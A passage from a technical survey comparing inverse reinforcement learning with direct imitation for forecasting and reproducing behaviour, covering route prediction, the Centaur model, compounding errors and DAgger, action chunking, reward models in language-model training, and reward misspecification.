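A script can predict the movements of a guard pacing a corridor better than a goal can. In the middle of the corridor, the guard walks left on half of all visits and right on the other half. If the state contains only the guard's position, any policy must give the same forecast on every visit, so it is right only half the time. A program that also stores the guard's current direction is always right.

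The analyst could add the guard's direction to the state and reward the guard for continuing until the wall, but that reward would only restate the script. Inferring a goal is useful when one simple aim explains many different actions, as when a single destination explains 50 turns, but much less useful when the actions are simple and the aim is obscure.

Habits and goals lead to different forecasts when circumstances change. In the earlier commuting example, roadworks add three minutes to the main road, and the fitted reward predicts that the commuter will take it only 26% of the time. A script based on the habit of taking the main road might predict 95%. The analyst can give the two models even odds at first and update them as the commuter makes choices. If the commuter takes the main road on the first two mornings of the roadworks, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the script to 93%.

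This calculation assumes that the commuter knows about the roadworks, since otherwise the goal-based model would also favour the main road.

### A model trained on ten million choices

The most ambitious test of direct learning is Centaur, a language model that Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including the instructions, what each participant saw, and what the participant chose. These cover more than 60,000 people and 10 million choices. They then trained Llama 3.1, an existing language model with 70 billion parameters, to predict the choices.

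In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of withheld participants better than specialised psychological models did, even though those models came from researchers who had studied that kind of task closely. It also predicted choices when a familiar task about spaceships became one about magic carpets, when a gambling task had three options instead of two, and in a logic test unlike anything in its training data. These results suggest that direct learners can do more than repeat patterns from situations they have already seen.

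Critics have mostly questioned whether Centaur resembles a human mind. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) tested it outside the normal range of human ability. It could recall as many as 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. This may not matter to an analyst who only wants forecasts for ordinary tasks, but forecasts for unusual tasks may be unreliable because nothing in the model represents the limit on human memory.

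*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova et al., 2025) reports that Centaur predicts a person's next choice well when it sees their real earlier choices, but that its behaviour departs systematically from human data when it has to generate a participant's choices by itself. Forecasting a whole trip also requires the model to continue from its own predictions.

The spaceship task involves planning over only two steps. The first choice affects where the participant ends up, and the second leads to a reward. An approach's success on this task is weak evidence that it can predict choices whose consequences arrive 50 steps later.

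### Sorting the results

The studies differ so much that counting how often each approach wins would mean little. The table arranges them by the conditions that seem to matter most.

| Test | Data for the direct learner | Change from training | Goal | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh turns | 80% of the taxi trips | New trips | Known | Hybrid |
| Shanghai routes | 100 or 1,000 trips | New destinations | Known | IRL, by a wide margin |
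| Shanghai routes | 10,000 trips | New destinations | Known | IRL and direct network about equal |
| Chess moves | Huge archives of games | New games | Known | Imitation, slightly better with search |
| Scripts on a grid | 900 recordings | None, or a new grid | Hidden | Programs |

Whether there is enough data depends on how varied the situations are. Ten thousand trips were enough for a direct network in a district with 712 road segments, but they would cover a road system of 300,000 segments very thinly. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual rule that imitation works when data are abundant and the new situations resemble the old ones, and that otherwise the analyst needs stronger assumptions about the policy, such as those of IRL. The Shanghai results fit this rule well. Centaur's success with new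 tasks suggests that a learner trained on enough varied data can handle new situations better than the rule implies.

A planner should help most when the road network changes, but none of these tests includes a real change to the network. Zhao and Liang removed a road from their map and produced plausible detours, but they couldn't score the forecast because no drivers had faced that closure. The successful forecasts for the San Francisco railway and the Mexican school subsidy involved real changes, but those studies didn't include a modern direct learner for comparison.

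Every road test in the table also gave the model the destination, which helps planners. When the destination is hidden, a planner has to spread its forecast over several possible goals, and a wrong list of goals can make it predict worse than a simple count of past turns. But in the earlier Pittsburgh test of guessing destinations, both models that assumed drivers make progress towards a goal beat the Markov model.

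A planner predicts well only if the agent plans roughly as the model assumes. Experienced taxi drivers come close to this, unlike ordinary chess players. Banerjee and colleagues simulated a driver who often fails to notice ice, then gave an IRL method 100 of that driver's trips. The method could fit the discount factor, the amount of random error and a bonus for driving on certain ice patches. The fitted model was noisier than the driver, visited different patches of ice and sometimes never reached the goal. A direct learner would probably have copied the driver's path in that scene quite well, but it would have had little basis for predicting the driver's path if the ice were elsewhere.

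## Which approach reproduces behaviour better

A model that forecasts a driver's next turn can start each forecast from the driver's true position, even if its last forecast was wrong, but a model that drives the car has to continue from wherever its own last action left it. Its mistakes can take it into situations that no demonstration covers, where it may make more mistakes. Researchers call this difference between the situations in training and those in use *distribution shift*.

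Direct imitation is especially vulnerable to distribution shift because the learner never acts during training. Many IRL methods do let the learner act, usually in a simulator, so any advantage over direct imitation can come from this practice as well as from the learned reward.

### One slip in a hundred steps

Suppose a robot has to walk 100 steps along the edge of a cliff. It copies its teacher well, but at each step it has a 1% chance of going over the edge, and every step it spends at the bottom counts as wrong. The chance that it has fallen by step t is 1 − 0.99ᵗ. Adding this up over the walk gives the average number of wrong steps:

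(1 − 0.99¹) + (1 − 0.99²) + … + (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 37

If each slip spoiled only its own step, the average would be 1.

The damage also grows faster than the length of the task. With a 0.1% chance of a slip at each step, the robot gets about 4.9 steps wrong on a walk of 100 steps and 18.8 on a walk of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the errors. Ross and Bagnell proved a general version of this in 2010. If a learner makes errors at a rate ε in the situations its teacher meets, the best general upper bound on its mistakes over T steps is of the order of T²ε, rather than the Tε we would hope for.

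That guarantee covers the worst case. Bagnell notes that T should stand for how long a mistake can matter, not for the number of decisions. If a driver who takes a wrong turn is always back on the route within five steps, a 1% error rate spoils at most about 5 steps in 100, or 10 in 200.

*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) uses two small problems to show how one mistake can affect later choices. In CLIFF, a single mistake leaves the learner permanently stuck, so instruction after that point can't help. In LOOP, the learner enters a state that the teacher never visited and may keep making errors there until the end. Instruction about that state would help.

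The driving game in Bagnell's account, where a model trained to copy a person's driving fell off the road three or four times per lap, resembles LOOP. He says a simple linear model was adequate for predicting the steering, and no amount of extra demonstrations stopped the falls. The demonstrator kept the car near the middle of the road, so the records contained very little about what to do at the edge.

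Dean Pomerleau dealt with this problem in the 1980s, when he trained a small neural network, ALVINN, to steer a real vehicle from camera images. His remedies included synthetic training data and extra emphasis on difficult examples.

### Asking the teacher about the learner's mistakes

If the learner needs to know what to do in situations of its own making, someone can ask the teacher. DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", does this in rounds:

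1. Start with an initial policy, for example one trained on ordinary demonstrations.
2. Let the current policy drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the teacher for the right action in each of those situations. In the driving game, the teacher holds a steering wheel and corrects the car throughout, but the game records these corrections without carrying them out.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on everything, and go back to step 2.

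With the same number of examples from the teacher as plain imitation, DAgger quickly reduced the falls to nearly zero per lap.

Its guarantee is that either the growing dataset becomes too hard for any policy of the chosen type to fit, or at least one of the policies trained along the way makes only about Tε mistakes. The guarantee requires a learning method whose average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. The good policy may not be the last one, although Bagnell says the last is often good enough in practice.

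Bagnell also describes a drone that learned in this way to fly through a dense forest nearly as effectively as its human pilot. It still crashed in one characteristic way. After the drone dodged a tree and the tree left the camera's view, the drone hit it sideways while avoiding the next one. More corrections would probably not have helped much, because the controller had no memory of the first tree.

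DAgger's advantage also depends on whether mistakes are reversible. Its worst-case loss is of the order of μTε, where μ is the extra loss from one wrong action if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover in three steps, the loss over 100 steps is of the order of 300ε, compared with 10,000ε for plain imitation. On the cliff, μ is as large as T, so DAgger's guarantee is the same as plain imitation's.

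The method also needs a teacher who is available to answer questions. An engineer with a year of archived taxi trips can't ask the drivers what they would have done at junctions they never reached.

### When longer tasks need no more demonstrations

The quadratic guarantee is based only on the error rate per step, but as with route forecasts, it also matters how the errors are spread. At a rate of 1%, independent errors affect 63% of 100-step walks, but if the errors fill every step of the walks they occur in, they affect only 1% of walks. The guarantee has to cover both cases because the error rate is the same.

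Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, count walks that contain any error instead of counting wrong steps. Their argument is easiest to follow for a teacher who always takes the same action in the same situation. Until the learner first disagrees with the teacher, both are on the same path, so the chance of at least one disagreement is the same whichever of them is walking. The teacher's own demonstrations can therefore measure it. A walk without a disagreement loses nothing, and any other walk loses at most R, the largest possible total reward. With n demonstrations this gives

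loss ≤ 8R · log(2|Π| / δ) / n

|Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses from, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The number of steps doesn't appear. With 1,000 candidate policies and 95% confidence, about 850 demonstrations are enough to keep the loss below a tenth of R, whether the task takes 50 steps or 5,000.

The result depends on several conditions, and each one matters.

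| Condition | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Training minimises log loss on the teacher's actions | A learner that minimises the number of wrong actions can match the result with a perfect fit, but a small shortfall in the fit may cost T times as much |
| The policies the learner can represent include the teacher's | The loss can again grow with T, and more data doesn't remove it |
| The policy uses the same parameters at every step | With separate parameters for each step, log\|Π\| grows with T, and so does the number of demonstrations |
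| The total reward is bounded, as when the only prize is for arriving | If every step can earn a point, R equals T and the guaranteed loss grows in proportion to T |
| The teacher never varies | The loss shrinks with √n instead of n, so halving it takes four times the data |

The condition on reward is less restrictive than it looks. A robot that earns a point per step can lose more on a longer walk, but the guaranteed limit on its loss stays the same share of its total reward. Randomness in the teacher's choices is a more serious problem. The number of steps still doesn't matter if the total reward is bounded, but if every step can earn a point, the number of demonstrations needed in the worst case grows with the square of the number of steps, even with DAgger.

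Foster and colleagues also prove that no method of questioning the teacher can improve on their result for every class of policies, though questioning can still help in particular cases. They construct a two-step task in which the teacher's first move is very complicated but correcting a bad first move is easy. DAgger learns the correction from a few attempts, while direct imitation has to learn the complicated move.

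Experiments tested the theory by training neural networks to copy other neural networks, called experts. One task was Walker2d, in which a stick figure has to walk to the right, and another was the Atari game Beamrider, in which a player shoots enemies. The expert's reward was scaled to average 1. For tasks of 50 to 500 steps, the number of steps made little difference to how far the copy's reward fell below the expert's. In Beamrider, the copies did better on longer tasks, perhaps because each demonstration contained more examples.

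In two other tests, however, a toy car avoiding obstacles did slightly worse on longer courses, and a small language model closing brackets in the right order did clearly worse on longer strings. The researchers attribute this to the expert's policy becoming more complicated as the task grows. As evidence, they use a measure based on the size of the expert networks' weights, which rose steeply for the brackets and only a little for the car. Their explanation is plausible, but the measure is a rough stand-in for how hard a policy is to learn.

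Each copy had the same architecture as its expert, so it could in principle represent the expert exactly. In the driving game, however, the expert was a person, and a linear model of a simplified screen image almost certainly can't represent everything a person does with a steering wheel. The falls in that game therefore don't contradict the theorem. Bagnell considers it generally far too strict to assume that the learner can represent its teacher.

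### A teacher the learner cannot represent

Suppose the best available policy still takes the wrong action on a fraction ε₀ of the teacher's steps. For a learner that minimises the number of wrong actions, the upper bound on the loss over T steps includes a term of order R · T · ε₀. Foster and colleagues say this term can't be improved in general. If ε₀ is 0.1%, the term is about 0.1R over 100 steps and R over 1,000.

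They also give a guarantee without the factor T for learners that use log loss. But this guarantee depends on the mismatch over whole trajectories, which can itself grow with the length of the task. If a policy gives the teacher's action a probability of 99.9% at every step, the mismatch is about 0.1 over 100 steps and 1.7 over 1,000.

Mismatches often arise because the teacher has information the learner lacks. Engineers often train a teacher in a simulator, where it receives the robot's exact position and speed, and then train a learner to copy it from camera images. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) bounds the loss from this missing information by adding up, over all steps, how uncertain the learner must be about the true state. If the most likely state has a probability of 99.9% at every step, then over 100 steps the bound is 20% of the largest possible reward.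 Over 1,000 steps it is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

An upper bound on the loss that grows with task length doesn't prove that the actual loss grows too. The researchers compared copying an expert with ordinary reinforcement learning from images, using simulated walkers, dogs and humanoids. Copying became less competitive as they added random disturbances to the motors. In their theoretical model, earlier images help identify the state when movements are predictable, but random movements keep adding uncertainty. They also found that an expert trained with extra motor noise could be better to copy. These results show that mismatch hurts imitation, but they are only indirect evidence that it hurts more on longer tasks, because the researchers varied the noise rather than the task length.

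### Small errors in continuous control

A predicted turn at a junction either matches the driver's or doesn't, but a copied steering angle is almost never exactly right, so counting the trips with any steering disagreement would count nearly all of them. The relevant test for steering is whether the vehicle and its controller make small deviations larger or smaller.

If a deviation grows by 10% at every step, one millimetre becomes nearly 14 metres after 100 steps. If deviations shrink by 10% at every step, the total never exceeds about a centimetre, even when each step adds a new error of one millimetre. Control engineers call the second kind of system *stable*.

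*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) starts from a result by Simchowitz and colleagues from the same year. Even if a system is stable both by itself and under the expert's control, a smooth policy that copies the expert using only the current state can make the system unstable, so that its errors grow exponentially with the number of steps. If the system is unstable without the expert's control, in some cases no method that learns only from the expert's demonstrations can avoid this exponential growth.

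Zhang and colleagues prove that two common practices avoid the problem of compounding errors. The first is *action chunking*, in which the policy predicts a sequence of actions and carries out several of them before it uses a new observation. Until then, the policy can't react to its own errors and make them worse, and if the system is stable by itself, the errors shrink. The second is to add random noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations, so that the records show how the expert recovers from small deviations. Unlike DAgger, this needs only one round of data collection. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, adding enough noise worked about as well as more elaborate methods that query the expert repeatedly. On a simulated humanoid, it was more reliable than DAgger.

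Foster and colleagues found that length had almost no effect in Walker2d, which is also a continuous-control task. This is compatible with the negative results, which prove only that error grows exponentially in some systems. Engineers should still test for exponential growth, particularly with machines that fall over when nobody controls them.

### Why acting in chunks helps robots

Nearly all recent robots trained by imitation use action chunking, and the usual explanation is that fewer decisions leave fewer opportunities for errors to compound. Two 2026 studies suggest that this is only part of the reason.

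In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) trained policies on 90 simulated manipulation tasks, with 50 human demonstrations of each. They found that an observation from ten steps earlier predicted the person's action better than the current one did. They then made the policy choose a new action at every step from an old observation. These delayed policies succeeded at least as often as policies that acted in chunks, even though they made as many decisions as an ordinary policy.

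In some other settings, a fixed delay explained only part of the advantage, and the researchers attribute the rest to an effect like averaging several models. The first action in a chunk relies on a fresh observation, the second on one that is a step old, and so on. A single chunked policy therefore behaves like a mixture of policies with different delays. Choosing the delay at random at each step matched chunking in all their simulated and real-world tests, and deliberately training a mixture did better than chunking in many of them.

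*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) emphasises the demonstrator's memory, which can again produce behaviour that the learner can't represent. If a person pauses for a second before grasping a cup, a robot that receives only the latest image or two can't tell whether the pause has just begun or is about to end, so it may wait too long or not at all. A chunk of actions can contain the whole pause.

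To test the idea, the team varied how many actions the robot carried out before using a new observation, from 1 to 15. Carrying out one action at a time was generally best when the expert's actions depended only on the current situation, but longer sequences helped when the expert also relied on the past. On a furniture-assembly task, changes meant to reduce compounding errors, including a variant of DAgger, had a much smaller effect than changing the type of expert. Long sequences stopped helping once the policy received a long enough history of observations.

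Zhang and colleagues found that chunking helped on one precise task even when the expert used only the current state. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the learner had too little data, or that keeping only the successful attempts of an expert that succeeded about 70% of the time changed what the demonstrations contained. They do not settle which explanation is right. Their own experiments used at least 200 demonstrations per task, so compounding errors may well matter more when only a few dozen are available.

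### What practice in a simulator adds

IRL offers another way to deal with the learner's own mistakes, without a teacher to answer questions. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, point out that IRL and the broader family of imitation methods usually assume access to the environment, so the learner can produce any number of rollouts.

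Training then compares the learner's rollouts with the demonstrations. Swamy and colleagues describe this as a game between the learner, which chooses a policy π, and an opponent called the *discriminator*, which chooses a scoring function f:

min over π, max over f of (1/T) · ( E_π[ Σ f(s, a) ] − E_teacher[ Σ f(s, a) ] )

Each E is an average over complete trajectories, and each sum runs over the T steps. The discriminator searches for something the learner does more than the teacher, such as spending time on the verge of the road, and the learner changes its policy to remove the difference. In effect, −f is a reward under which the teacher outperforms the learner. If no allowed f separates them, the learner does as well as the teacher under every reward in the allowed set, including the teacher's true reward if the set contains it. Abbeel and Ng's matching of feature totals uses the same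 idea, with f limited to weighted sums of known features.

The best-known method of this kind is GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon published in 2016. A neural network called the discriminator is trained to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the teacher's, and the learner receives reward when its behaviour is hard to distinguish. Swamy and colleagues count GAIL among the methods that solve this game or a related one.

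The robot on the cliff shows why rollouts help. Along the teacher's path, the robot differs from its teacher on 1% of steps. In its own rollouts, it spends about 37% of its steps at the bottom of the cliff, where the teacher never goes, and the discriminator can penalise all of these steps. Swamy and colleagues give the following worst-case losses for an error of ε in each kind of comparison.

| What training compares | What it requires | Worst-case loss |
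|---|---|---|
| Actions in situations from the teacher's trips | Demonstrations only | of the order of εT² |
| Actions in situations from the learner's trips | An environment and a teacher who answers questions | of the order of εμT |
| Whole trips by the learner and the teacher | Demonstrations and an environment | of the order of εT |

However, ε doesn't mean the same thing in each row. To reduce the gap in its rollouts to 1%, the robot on the cliff has to cut its chance of slipping at each step from 1% to about 0.02%. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge this when they call matching whole trips a harder problem with a stronger guarantee. The guarantee also assumes that training comes close to solving the game, which is difficult when both players are neural networks.

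Early results with these methods were uneven. Swamy and colleagues describe GAIL as brittle. They cite tests in which ValueDICE, a related method that can learn without new rollouts, did worse than direct imitation on several standard tasks. They also cite a sharp decline in the performance of SQIL, which fixes the discriminator in advance instead of training it. They were proposing competing algorithms, so they had reason to emphasise these weaknesses.

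For driving, the evidence for practice is stronger than the evidence for learning a reward. The driving game experiment compared direct imitation with DAgger, which learns no reward. The Shanghai taxi study scored its models on how well they matched drivers' routes, and IRL's lead on new destinations disappeared with enough data. Neither study measured how safely a car drives in traffic. A simulator for that purpose also has to reproduce other drivers' reactions. If simulated drivers always brake for the learner, it may learn to pull out in front of real drivers who won't.

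### Language models

Writing text is also a sequence of decisions. Sun and van der Schaar model it as an MDP in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and each action adds that token to the text. Training a model to predict the next token of human writing is therefore direct imitation with log loss. The model can produce rollouts by generating text, so no separate simulator is needed, but the reward is still missing.

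Companies usually train the language model further on people's preferences between pairs of texts. In the *offline* version, the model learns directly to raise the preferred text's probability relative to the other's. In the *online* version, a separate *reward model* first learns from the same preferences how to score texts, and the language model then writes new texts and learns from their scores. The choice between these versions is similar to the one between direct imitation and IRL, although the data are comparisons instead of demonstrations.

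In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why the online version tends to work better. Learning a reward first can't add information about what people prefer, because the reward model is trained on the same data. New texts the model writes don't add any either, because the reward model scores them.

They prove that under ideal conditions the two versions give the same result. A standard reward model assumes that

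P(text A preferred to text B) = 1 / (1 + exp( r(B) − r(A) ))

where r is a text's score. A difference of 1 in the score means that people prefer the better text 73% of the time. The offline version uses the same formula, with the log probability that the language model gives to each text as its score. Going the other way, the best policy for a given score, when randomness also earns a bonus, gives each text a probability proportional to exp(r). This is the maximum entropy rule for routes, applied to texts. If the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of scores, and training finds the best fit, fitting the score and then the policy leads to the same place as fitting the policy directly.

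Swamy and colleagues trained online and offline versions of a language model to summarise internet posts, using the same preference data, starting model and optimiser for both. In the online version, the language model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the language model trained on the best and the worst. GPT-4o judged the online version's summaries to be clearly better. Online training also improved a model that had already been trained offline, without any new human data.

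The team tested several explanations for the advantage of separate reward models. Nearly tripling the number of posts made almost no difference, which suggests that the extra texts did not merely make the search for a good policy easier. The advantage also remained when the data was narrow, which suggests that it did not come only from reward models being able to use more varied data. The team also found that a separate reward model predicted withheld preferences more accurately than a score built from the language model's own probabilities. This explains part of the advantage, but not why the separate model is more accurate when it starts from the same network and the same data.

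Their preferred explanation is that judging a good summary is simpler than writing one. Ng and Russell made a similar case for IRL. In a maze, for example, the reward can be learned just from seeing that people prefer paths that reach the exit without going through walls, while learning the policy directly requires data showing which way to go from every cell. If neural networks tend to learn simple functions from less data, the reward model should learn the simple rule first. Training a policy against that reward model then limits the search to policies that are good under some simple rule.

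In picking the best of several summaries, a reward model much smaller than the language model did about as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better. This result and the other experiments fit the explanation, but Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against it than against the alternatives. They ran these experiments on one task and one family of models. They also cite work on visual reasoning by Chu and colleagues from the same year as evidence that learning from rewards carries over better to unfamiliar problems.

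If the explanation is right, learning a reward first should help little when the reward is as complicated as the behaviour. This is true of the bus driver on route 12, so an engineer might as well copy the route. When it isn't obvious whether the reward or the behaviour is simpler, the engineer can train a small reward model and a large one on the same data. If the small model ranks new examples as well as the large one, the reward is probably simple enough to be worth learning.

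## When the assumed decision problem is wrong

A driver can take a toll tunnel or a free bridge to work. The tunnel is five minutes faster, but the driver uses it on only 10% of mornings. If this driver has the earlier commuter's penalty of 0.482 per minute, the tunnel carries an extra penalty equal to 9.6 minutes of driving. The driver may dislike paying tolls or driving through tunnels. As with the fast three-lane roads earlier, we can't tell which by observing more trips on the same roads.

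For many forecasts, the difference between the two explanations doesn't matter. If roadworks add five minutes to the bridge, both predict that the driver will take the tunnel on 55% of mornings. But the forecasts differ if the city lifts the toll. The driver would then take the tunnel on 92% of mornings if the toll was the reason for avoiding it, still 10% if the reason is a dislike of tunnels, and 53% if both dislikes contribute equally.

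### What a record of choices can identify

Even with unlimited data and the right choice rule, an analyst can't recover the reward exactly. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) distinguishes between rewards that have the same best policies and rewards that rank all policies in the same order. A driver who always takes the best route reveals only which route is best. If that route closes, the analyst needs to know which is second best, and two rewards that fit the record perfectly may give different answers.

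An agent that makes random mistakes reveals more, because the worse options show up in the record at different rates. Under the action rule or the causal entropy rule, complete knowledge of the agent's choice probabilities is enough to rank every policy. Two kinds of ambiguity remain. One is *potential shaping*, which attaches an arbitrary number Φ to each state and changes the reward to

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

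This works like a deposit. Suppose a driver with a discount factor of 0.99 pays 100 on entering a tunnel and gets 101.01 back one step later. The refund is worth 100 on entry, so the deposit never affects the driver's choices and can't be inferred from any record of them.

The other ambiguity arises when an action's result is uncertain, because only the average reward affects the agent's choice. Suppose a driver parks illegally where the chance of a ticket is 10%. All three rewards below give parking there an average reward of −5, so they predict the same behaviour until the city doubles its patrols and the chance of a ticket rises.

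| Reward without a ticket | Reward with a ticket | Average at 10% | Average at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −50 | −5 | −10 |
| −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| 45 | −455 | −5 | −55 |

The top row is the most plausible only if the analyst adds a common-sense assumption that is not in the record. Data from a district with more patrols would distinguish between the three rows. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 result by Cao and colleagues that combining several environments reduces this kind of ambiguity.

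### Goals and errors

All of this assumes that the analyst knows how the agent turns rewards into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a reward R and a *planner* p, a function that turns any reward into a policy and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. They suppose that the analyst can already predict the person's behaviour perfectly, as a policy π, and is looking for a pair (p, R) with p(R) = π.

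Far too many pairs fit. For the driver who avoids the tunnel, they include these:

| What the driver wants | How the driver plans |
|---|---|
| Short trips without tolls | Fairly well |
| Nothing | By a fixed rule that ignores the reward |
| To make exactly the turns the driver makes | By taking the best-rewarded next action |
| Long trips with tolls | By choosing whatever serves this goal worst |

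Preferring the simplest pair does not rule out the "wants nothing" pair or the "wants exactly these turns" pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that writes it out. Running the planner on the reward produces the behaviour, so no pair that fits can have a program much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. But a few extra lines turn a program for the behaviour into a program for either of these two pairs, so both are about as simple as any pair that fits can be. Similarly, the program for the driver who wants long trips and plans perversely is only two minus signs longer than the program for the sensible driver.

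They then argue that the sensible pair is more complicated than the degenerate ones because it has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would need many such details. This part of the argument is qualitative, and they call it a conjecture. If they are right and the sensible pair takes, say, 100 more bits to write down, a prior that halves with every extra bit makes that pair 2¹⁰⁰ times less likely than a degenerate one.

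Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their argument depends on the choice of programming language, because in some languages the sensible pair has the shortest program. They have to assume a "reasonable" language, and there is no agreed definition of one.

Another objection is that people judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions* and say that observation can't supply them. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, agree that some of these assumptions are necessary, but point out that they can be much weaker than perfect rationality.

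The argument is a serious problem for a machine meant to serve a person's goals, because the pairs imply opposite actions for the machine. It is much less of a problem for prediction, because every pair in the table produces the same behaviour in every situation that π covers. The shortest program for that behaviour may well contain a route planner and a number for the dislike of tolls, and its forecasts are the same whether or not anyone calls that number a desire.

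The distinction between goals and errors does matter for forecasts when a change affects only one of them. Suppose the motorway takes 21 minutes and an avenue takes 25, but a driver chooses the avenue on 80% of mornings. The driver may dislike the motorway enough to accept 6.9 extra minutes to avoid it, or may wrongly believe that it takes 27.9 minutes. If the driver then installs an app that shows the true times, a driver who dislikes the motorway will still use it on 20% of mornings, but one who was mistaken will use it on 87%. Someone who knew π perfectly would already know how the driver reacts to the app, but an analyst who has only records from before the app would not.

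### How small errors in the model affect the reward

Analysts usually make normative assumptions by picking a choice rule, discount factor and transition probabilities. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) calculate how far the inferred reward can be from the true one when these are slightly wrong. Their distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if the orders are opposite. Skalse and Abate describe a distance of 0.5 as very large.

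| What is slightly wrong | Best possible guarantee on the distance |
|---|---|
| The discount factor | No better than 0.5, however small the error |
| The transition probabilities | No better than 0.5, however small the error |
| The observed choice probabilities | No better than 1, however small the error |
| How consistent the agent is | 0, however large the error |

The invisible deposit shows the problem with assuming the wrong discount factor. A driver with a factor of 0.99 doesn't care about a deposit of 10,000 if the refund a step later is 10,101. With a factor of 0.98, the same deposit is a net cost of about 101. An analyst who had the true reward but assumed 0.98 would predict that the driver avoids the tunnel at almost any price. To fit the driver's actual trips, the analyst would have to change the reward. The parking example shows the same problem with transition probabilities.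 With the reward in its bottom row, raising the assumed chance of a ticket from 10% to 11% doubles the average cost from 5 to 10.

Small errors in the observed choices affect the inferred reward most when the agent is nearly indifferent. If a driver prefers left to right by 0.01 units, the action rule predicts 50.25% left turns. If the driver prefers right by the same amount, it predicts 49.75%. These two rewards are as far apart as possible on Skalse and Abate's scale, but an analyst would need about 160,000 recorded choices before either rate differed from an even split by two standard errors. Confusing the two rewards barely affects forecasts, because both predict about 50% left turns.

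If the analyst misjudges how consistent the agent's choices are, the inferred reward is only multiplied by a constant. This doesn't change the ranking of policies, and it doesn't change the forecasts if the analyst predicts with the same assumption.

Skalse and Abate conclude that mild misspecification can lead to very large errors and that people should use IRL cautiously to infer preferences. The mathematics shows that small errors can't be guaranteed under mild misspecification. It doesn't show that typical errors are large, because the worst cases use rewards with huge parts that cancel out. A reward built from 22 road features probably can't contain such parts. Skalse and Abate recognise that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of the problem, but only if the true reward is among those that remain.

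Their results also concern preferences rather than forecasts. A reward fitted with the wrong discount factor still reproduces the recorded choices when the analyst plans with the same wrong factor, but the forecast becomes unreliable when conditions change, as when the toll is lifted.

### Plans longer than the record

The errors so far have been wrong numbers in the model, but a model can also leave out what explains the agent's behaviour. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans raised this problem in a 2017 essay, *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, for agents with long-term plans and for agents who know things the analyst doesn't.

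A trainee taxi driver might spend 100 evenings driving without passengers to learn the streets for a licensing exam. Each evening costs 60 in lost fares, but the licence is worth 10,000, or 100 per evening of practice, so the plan is worthwhile. An analyst has records of the first 20 evenings, knows nothing about the exam, and models each evening as a separate decision problem. The analyst can then explain the practice only by giving aimless driving a reward of more than 60 per evening.

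This model predicts the next 80 evenings perfectly. On the evening after the exam, it predicts another night of aimless driving, but the driver starts picking up passengers. Its predictions would also be wrong if, on evening 30, the city cancelled the exam. It also gives the wrong estimate of how much money would get the driver to stop practicing. If missing any evening means failing, a trainee with ten evenings left gives up 600 in fares to gain 10,000 by passing, and would refuse anything below 1,000 per evening. The fitted model instead gives every evening's practice the same value.

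Records of the first 20 evenings from a thousand other trainees would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong reward. The analyst needs either some records that continue past the exam or an answer from a trainee. The agent here is planning beyond the end of the record, whereas an agent with a short planning horizon plans less far ahead than the model assumes.

Private information causes a different error, in which the analyst mistakes consistent choices for careless ones. Suppose the motorway is ten minutes faster than the back road, and a driver always takes it unless the radio reports a jam, which happens on 20% of days. An analyst without the traffic reports sees an 80/20 split and fits a penalty of 0.14 per minute, less than a third of the commuter's. If a new shortcut saves five minutes, the model predicts that the driver will use it 67% of the time, but the driver would use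 it every time the road was clear.

The analyst may also be wrong about which options the agent has. If the person who avoids the toll tunnel drives a van that is too tall for it, they will still avoid it after the toll is lifted. Skalse and Abate, citing *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), report that errors of this kind can be catastrophic.

### Building known biases into the model

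The usual choice rules treat mistakes as random, so the best option is always the most likely one. When a bias leads someone to take the worse option 80% of the time, the fitted reward has to make that option the better one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Evans and colleagues, who found that such repeated mistakes distort the inference.

One remedy is to build the agent's bias into the planner. Most IRL methods discount the future exponentially, but behavioural research suggests that people's discounting is closer to hyperbolic. In one hyperbolic form, for example, a reward t steps away is worth its size divided by 1 + t. Suppose someone is driving home to a dinner worth 10, eight steps away, and will pass a burger bar worth 6 in six steps. Dinner is worth 1.11 now and the burger 0.86, so the driver plans to go home. Five steps later, dinner is worth 2.5 and the burger 3, so the driver stops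 for the burger.

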